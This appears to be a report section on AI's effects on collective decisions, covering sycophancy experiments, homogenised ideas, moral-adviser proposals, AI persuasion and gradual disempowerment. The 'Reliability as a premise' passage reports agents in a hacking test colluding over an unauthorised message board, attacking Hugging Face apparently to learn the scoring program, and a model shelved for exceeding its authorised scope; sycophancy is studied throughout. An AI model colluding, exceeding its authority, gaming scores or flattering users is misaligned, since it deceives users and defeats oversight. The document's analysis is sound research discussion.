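Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users, could make people worse at settling disagreements even if they lose no skills. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 LLMs approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They compared the LLMs' replies with human judgements on three sets of texts:

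- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of their replies. The LLMs' average rate was 48 points higher.
- The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had judged to be at fault. The LLMs sided with the author in 51 per cent of cases.
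- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the LLMs endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49 per cent more often than people do. The figure seems to be the average of the three results above. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, and the LLMs endorsed users more than twice as often as people did on the general requests. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, and newer models may behave differently.

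The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which the Reddit community had blamed the author, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were wrong. In a third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight turns. The researchers had set the system to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

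| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, produced the smallest effects. In relative terms, participants in the sycophantic chats rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical AI reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

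Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the live chat, they also expressed more trust in the sycophantic system's ability and integrity and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or honest. These preferences give developers a reason to keep sycophancy, because they train models partly on users' ratings and benefit when users return.

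These experiments show that a sycophantic adviser leaves people less willing to make amends than a critical one does. They had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they can't show how either adviser compares with having none. Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may leave people worse off than if they had never asked, which is plausible but untested. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

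The effect on a dispute could be larger if both sides consult such a system and each becomes more certain of being right. Nobody tested this here, because only one side of each conflict took part. A shared mediator such as the Habermas Machine should be less likely to favour one side, since it is designed to find a statement that the whole group will accept.

### Better individual work, less variety

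When many people use the same AI system, their ideas may become more alike even as each person's work improves. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), people who used AI wrote more novel and useful stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. A publisher who receives a thousand stories based on similar AI suggestions has less variety to choose from, even if the suggestions helped each writer. The same applies to a city that asks its residents for ideas about reducing traffic.

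How much a person benefits from working with AI depends partly on what the AI replaces. In an experiment described in the preprint *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, 208 participants thought of unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, either with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 people). The apparent advantage of working with GPT-4o came mainly from its longer answers. People's own contributions were worse than those of people with a human partner, and the human–AI pairs' ideas were no more original or diverse than the human pairs' ideas. The human pairs also got better at working together as the experiment went on.

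PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports a similar result from another experiment, in which pairs of people produced more original ideas than people working with ChatGPT or Google. Both results are compatible with Doshi and Hauser's, because the two experiments compared AI with a human partner, while Doshi and Hauser compared writers with and without AI. AI may help people who would otherwise work alone but be a poor substitute for a colleague.

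AI can also widen the range of what people try. In Li and colleagues' hidden-word game, people tried more varied words when Gemini played some of the rounds, although they did not start from a list of Gemini's suggestions.

A loss of variety also affects estimates, because shared errors do not cancel out. Suppose a town wants to know how many homes a severe flood would reach, and the true number is 1,000. Each resident's estimate is typically off by 300, with no tendency to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The average of n residents' estimates is then typically off by 300/√n.

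Now suppose all the residents first ask the same chatbot, which says 1,200, and each moves halfway towards that figure. Their own errors shrink to 150, but they now share an error of 100. The typical error of their average is

√(150²/n + 100²)

| Number of residents | Typical error without the chatbot | Typical error with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100 |

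In this example, the chatbot improves each resident's estimate but makes a large group's estimate much worse. Asking more people reduces only the first term of the formula, so the error never falls below 100. The chatbot therefore helps groups of up to six people and harms larger ones.

This result assumes that the residents had no shared error to begin with. If none of them remembers a severe flood and they estimate 800 on average, moving halfway towards 1,200 brings their average to the correct figure of 1,000, so a common source of information can correct a mistake they share. Relying on a common source is most dangerous where people would otherwise have made different mistakes. Using several chatbots would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

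### Remedies

One remedy is for people to **record their own judgement before they see the AI's**. In the flood example, the town could average the residents' first estimates and consult the chatbot separately, which would keep the typical error of 100 residents at 30. The pooled diagnoses in Zöller and colleagues' study had this advantage, because the physicians had answered without seeing the LLMs' answers.

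Answering before seeing the AI's answer less clearly helps people who then have to make the final decision themselves. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and in four of the studies they mostly erred by keeping their own wrong answers. Committing to an answer first may therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. But every study used this order, so the results cannot show how much it contributed. Budzyń and colleagues recommend research on whether "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think a case through before they accept a system's answer, could protect against deskilling.

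**Outcome feedback** can teach people when to trust an AI system, as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggested, but it may not preserve their own skill. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer immediately saw the correct solution, yet the AI group did worse at the end. People who copied correct answers from the AI made few mistakes and so received little of this feedback. The feedback would help people learn only if it concerned an answer they had worked out themselves.

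The best evidence is for AI that helps people find an answer without giving it to them. In their school trial, Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor with structured support for learning. Liu and colleagues report that this version partly prevented the harm to students' later performance.

Liu and colleagues' own data provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In their second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, compared with 65 per cent for those who said they had mainly asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although neither group had used AI. Those who avoided AI were therefore probably more able or motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. Liu and colleagues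 leave open whether a Socratic AI, which would lead people to an answer by asking questions, could keep the benefits of assistance without making people give up sooner.

An assistant that shows evidence without a verdict, like the one in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, also lets people draw their own conclusion, though this may take longer.

**Labels and changes of tone** did little to reduce the effects of sycophancy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. A neutral, machine-like style made no significant difference either. Changing the content of replies is more promising, since participants who received critical replies were more willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test models for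 sycophancy before release, because users' preferences give developers little reason to reduce it.

Liu and colleagues likewise doubt that measures aimed at users, such as Socratic AI or time limits, will solve the problem while complete answers remain so easy to get. A school can choose a tutor that withholds answers, and a hospital can require doctors to do some examinations without AI. But people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel choose it for themselves, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

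## Arguments about entrusting collective decisions to AI

Most proposals for human–AI partnership leave the final decision to people. Some philosophers doubt that people deserve this role, because global problems demand more concern for strangers and future generations than most people have. If these philosophers are right, society may need AI to improve people's moral decisions as well as their forecasts and diagnoses.

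### Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) argue that people's power to act has outgrown their morality. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. Their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and they feel little responsibility for what they fail to do or for harm they cause only together with many others. Climate change involves all these weaknesses. Each driver adds a tiny share of the emissions, and most of the victims are strangers, many not yet born.

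Societies have shown restraint, but mainly when they were so small that everyone knew everyone else or when a wise dictator ruled the whole territory. Neither condition holds for the planet. Persson and Savulescu doubt that technology can make up for the lack of restraint, since rich countries have long been able to relieve much of the hunger and disease in poor ones but have been unwilling to do so. They also doubt that moral education works fast enough, given its modest results over 2,500 years. They therefore want research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, although they admit that such methods are practically impossible now and may come too late.

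Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis is open to dispute. Steven Pinker credits better reasoning with a long decline in violence. They accept the decline but reply that a single violent act can now kill far more people. The group experiments raise another doubt, because cooperation in them depended heavily on the rules. In McKee and colleagues' game, groups with an AI planner cooperated far more than groups with fixed links, although nothing was done to improve the players' morals.

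Persson and Savulescu argue that inventions and institutions cannot avert disaster unless morally responsible people control them, and that voters who care little about the future may never adopt better rules. An AI adviser is also an invention that people control, so their argument supports relying on AI only if AI can change what people care about, or if people need less moral improvement than Persson and Savulescu believe.

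### Moral advisers and Socratic assistants

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would help people live up to values they already hold. The user would state moral criteria or answer questions from which the software would infer them. The software would then gather the relevant facts, work out the likely consequences and rank the options by how well they meet those criteria. Experts would set basic limits, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal.

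One of their examples of a collective decision is the response to disease in the 1990s. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. A sudden outbreak attracts more attention than a familiar disease. An AI adviser could estimate how each disease would spread and look for the most effective policy that still respected privacy and freedom of movement.

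Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this leaves the user too passive. Once the software has the user's values, the user only accepts or rejects its conclusions, and may never question those values. In their alternative, the user proposes an answer and the system examines it, as Socrates did in conversation. The system checks the facts, asks what vague words mean and points out faulty logic. It may also warn that the user has slept too little to think clearly, but the user makes the decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves.

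Lara and Deckers contrast both designs with "exhaustive enhancement", in which people simply obey the machine. They reject it partly because people disagree about which moral theory to program into it, and partly because it would rule out moral progress. For example, a system built on common nineteenth-century opinions might still give answers that support slavery.

| Proposal | What the AI supplies | What people supply |
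|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enhancement | The moral judgement and the decision | The original design, then obedience |
| Artificial moral adviser | Facts, calculations and a ranking of options | Moral criteria and the final decision |
| Socratic assistant | Questions, facts and criticism | The first answer, the reasoning and the final decision |

The moral adviser and the Socratic assistant correct ignorance and inconsistency, but Persson and Savulescu's main complaint is about motivation. If a voter cares little about people in the year 2100, the adviser will apply that indifference consistently. The assistant might or might not lead the voter to reconsider.

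Both designs also serve individuals. Citizens with their own advisers would still have to agree on one policy, and they might disagree more stubbornly if each had a well-reasoned case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) come closer to a collective decision in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, which proposes a method for building human moral judgement into AI while correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is the allocation of donated kidneys.

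### Reliability as a premise

An adviser of either kind is useful only if it does the job people give it and stays within the authority they grant it. Two events in 2026 showed that developers cannot assume an adviser will do both.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

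In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Neither event shows that AI systems give dishonest moral advice. The agents at Hugging Face had tools and a hacking task, whereas a simple adviser only produces text. But the attack suggests that several copies of one model may be poor checks on one another, since hundreds of agents worked together against the rules. It also shows that a system rewarded for its score may pursue that score and neglect the purpose behind it. An adviser trained on users' approval could do this unnoticed by flattering them.

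The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is partly reassuring, because internal tests found the problem before release. But the public had to rely on the company to run the tests and act on the results. A government should therefore demand stronger evidence of reliability if it lets an AI system move money or issue orders than if it only reads the system's advice.

### Recognising good advice

Even if an AI adviser is reliable and wise, people who consult it because their own judgement is poor would need good judgement to choose it over a worse one. Andersson (2014) directs a similar objection at Persson and Savulescu in *Moral enhancement won't work*, whose full title adds "for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable". Persson and Savulescu themselves call this a bootstrapping problem, because the people who have to use moral enhancement wisely are the same people who need it, and they have used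 many other technologies unwisely.

The studies of sycophancy and of moral advice support the worry, since people can mistake flattery for objectivity and good prose for good judgement.

A partial solution is to judge advisers by their results. A patient can choose a surgeon by survival rates without understanding surgery. Suppose one adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. After ten decisions, the better adviser has about a 78 per cent chance of having more right answers, and after 50, about 98 per cent. A hospital can collect 50 comparable cases in weeks, but a government may face a comparable decision about war only once in a generation.

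Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, offer a reply that does not require a track record. They distinguish deferring to a source from being inspired by it. Someone who believes a friend's report that it is raining depends on the friend's honesty, but if the friend points to the window, the listener can look. Even a joke can lead a scientist to notice an error in her own paper. People can therefore learn from an AI system they have no reason to trust, provided they check for themselves what it points out.

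This works well for a forgotten interest group or a contradiction in an argument, but less well for a forecast from a complex climate model, which most citizens cannot check. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people's patience, knowledge and abilities limit what they can learn in this way, so it is least useful for questions on which people need an expert.

Persson and Savulescu's own account also makes the problem look less severe. They say that moral enhancement largely means getting people to do what they already believe is right. If so, many people could recognise good advice about the climate or world poverty, but getting them to follow it would be harder.

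### The adviser's values and its owners

Someone has to decide which facts an AI adviser searches for, which options it lists and what it refuses to discuss, even if it takes its values from the user. Giubilini and Savulescu would leave the basic moral limits to a group of experts, but somebody has to choose the experts. Lara and Deckers warn that the designers of an exhaustive system might pursue their own ends. The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers propose is not neutral either, because which claims it questions can influence the conclusion.

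An adviser's slight leaning has more effect when many groups consult the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 towns vote on whether to build a reservoir, and in 100 of them the vote is close enough for advice to decide it. If each town consults a different engineer, some will favour building and others will oppose it, so their leanings will partly cancel out. If every town consults the same AI system and it leans slightly towards building, the 100 close votes could all go in favour of building, in which case the system's owner would have decided them without holding office in any of the towns.

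Human advice also reflects values. Civil servants, newspapers and consultants influence what politicians consider, and few of them declare their assumptions. Outsiders can test an AI model more thoroughly than a human adviser. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only the religion of the people affected or the party that proposed the policy. These tests are useful only if officials use the version that was tested, and developers update their models often.

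Another remedy is to have several advisers. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes a set of AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, so that users meet several points of view. This would protect people from a single moral doctrine, but they would still depend on a single owner if one company built all the interlocutors on the same model. To avoid this, a public body would need advisers from competing suppliers and the ability to replace any of them.

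Lara and Deckers point out that if competing systems each follow a different moral theory and people simply obey their own system, people lose the chance to reach agreement. Lara and Deckers also describe a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which more than two million people from over 200 countries and territories judged moral dilemmas for driverless cars. The answers varied significantly between cultures. A single system would have to override some of these views, while many systems would leave people to settle the disagreement through politics.

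### Persuasion

Giubilini and Savulescu hope their AI adviser might even become a "persuader". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show how good AI already is at persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The best-performing experts could win up to £1,000.

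The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In a fourth experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by about 21 pence.

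The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

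People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

These systems had instructions to persuade, so the results do not show that an adviser asked for balanced information would push people towards one side. Persuasion can also be beneficial. An AI system that gives people many accurate facts may leave them better informed than a political leaflet would, and some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

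Hackenburg and colleagues add that campaigners would struggle to get voters into 14-minute conversations outside a paid study. An AI adviser would hardly have this problem, because people consult it voluntarily and may do so every day. If they kept returning, it would matter less that the effect of a single conversation fades.

Persuasion therefore remains a serious risk even for users who keep the final decision. Limiting an AI adviser to short replies might reduce its influence to that of a skilled person, but users would lose some useful information. An institution could also ask a second system to argue the opposite case and have people check the main claims. The experiments tested neither safeguard in an advisory setting. Hackenburg and colleagues expect accuracy to depend more on those who build and deploy AI than on its audience.

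### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone deceiving them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and AI systems never make a coordinated attempt to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. Governments need workers who pay tax, soldiers who follow orders and officials who apply the law. This dependence gave rulers a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than elections, although people rarely notice it because it has always existed.

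AI could weaken this dependence step by step:

1. A company or government gives work to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and rivals that refuse fall behind.
2. The institution then depends less on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. Strikes, protests and refusals to obey cost it less, so it has less reason to give people what they want.
4. Those who profit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

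Suppose citizens' work generates 60 per cent of a government's revenue, so a general strike threatens most of its income. If AI companies come to supply 95 per cent, the same strike threatens at most 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their citizens.

Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. They would still vote, but the important choices would come from systems that neither they nor the voters understood. A person's right to overrule an AI system also means little if an institution can ignore that person without consequences.

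In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this account as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds up the loss of control. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps long before AI became capable enough to replace them. Such conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, since people still decide whether to go through it.

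Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing economic power to weaken it and that a government with automated surveillance could stop protests early. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to succeed while institutions still need people, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect some resistance then. But he does not show that it would be strong enough or well directed, and he expects the conflict itself to be disruptive.

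The comparison with oil states is also consistent with either outcome. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so outside income does not inevitably free a government from answering to its citizens. Strong institutions built beforehand may protect citizens. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which a state might not need them.

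Their argument is a hypothesis about a process that has barely begun, so its probability is hard to estimate, but it shows how sensible decisions to use AI could add up to an arrangement that nobody would have chosen. It also suggests that a government should keep enough trained people to run essential services without its AI systems, because otherwise it cannot credibly threaten to stop using them.

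### The cost of refusing help

Each of these objections is a reason for caution, but caution can also harm people. Rejecting a system like the one in the Swedish screening trial, which saved radiologists much of their work, could make some women wait longer for a diagnosis. Withholding the risk score from social workers in Colorado would probably have left more children in danger.

Persson and Savulescu recognise a similar problem with halting science. An asteroid 1.5 to 2 kilometres wide could kill a billion people or more, and asteroids of that size strike about twice every million years, which averages out to about 2,000 deaths a year. People could not prevent these deaths without advanced technology. Persson and Savulescu still conclude that modern technology has created more catastrophic risk than it can remove. Someone who thinks AI could help prevent pandemics or wars might disagree.

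The harm done by refusing AI is a stronger reason to use it than to obey it. The radiologists and social workers benefited from systems with a narrow purpose, and people kept the authority to decide. Nobody has comparable evidence that a country would save lives by letting an AI system make its choices between health, liberty and prosperity.

Delay and adoption also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. A hospital that waits too long to adopt a good system can still adopt it later, though that won't help the patients who died in the meantime. If a government hands over so much authority that it can't take it back, the mistake harms everyone who comes later. Waiting too long is the more likely mistake with a well-tested diagnostic tool, while handing over too much authority is more likely with control over an army or a legal system.

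A government can test a system carefully while some people already benefit from it. Suppose a system would prevent 100 deaths a year across a country. If the government spends two years debating it, 200 people die whom the system would have saved. A two-year trial in half the country would save 100 of them if the system works. If the system does harm instead, the trial would reveal this before it spread to everyone.
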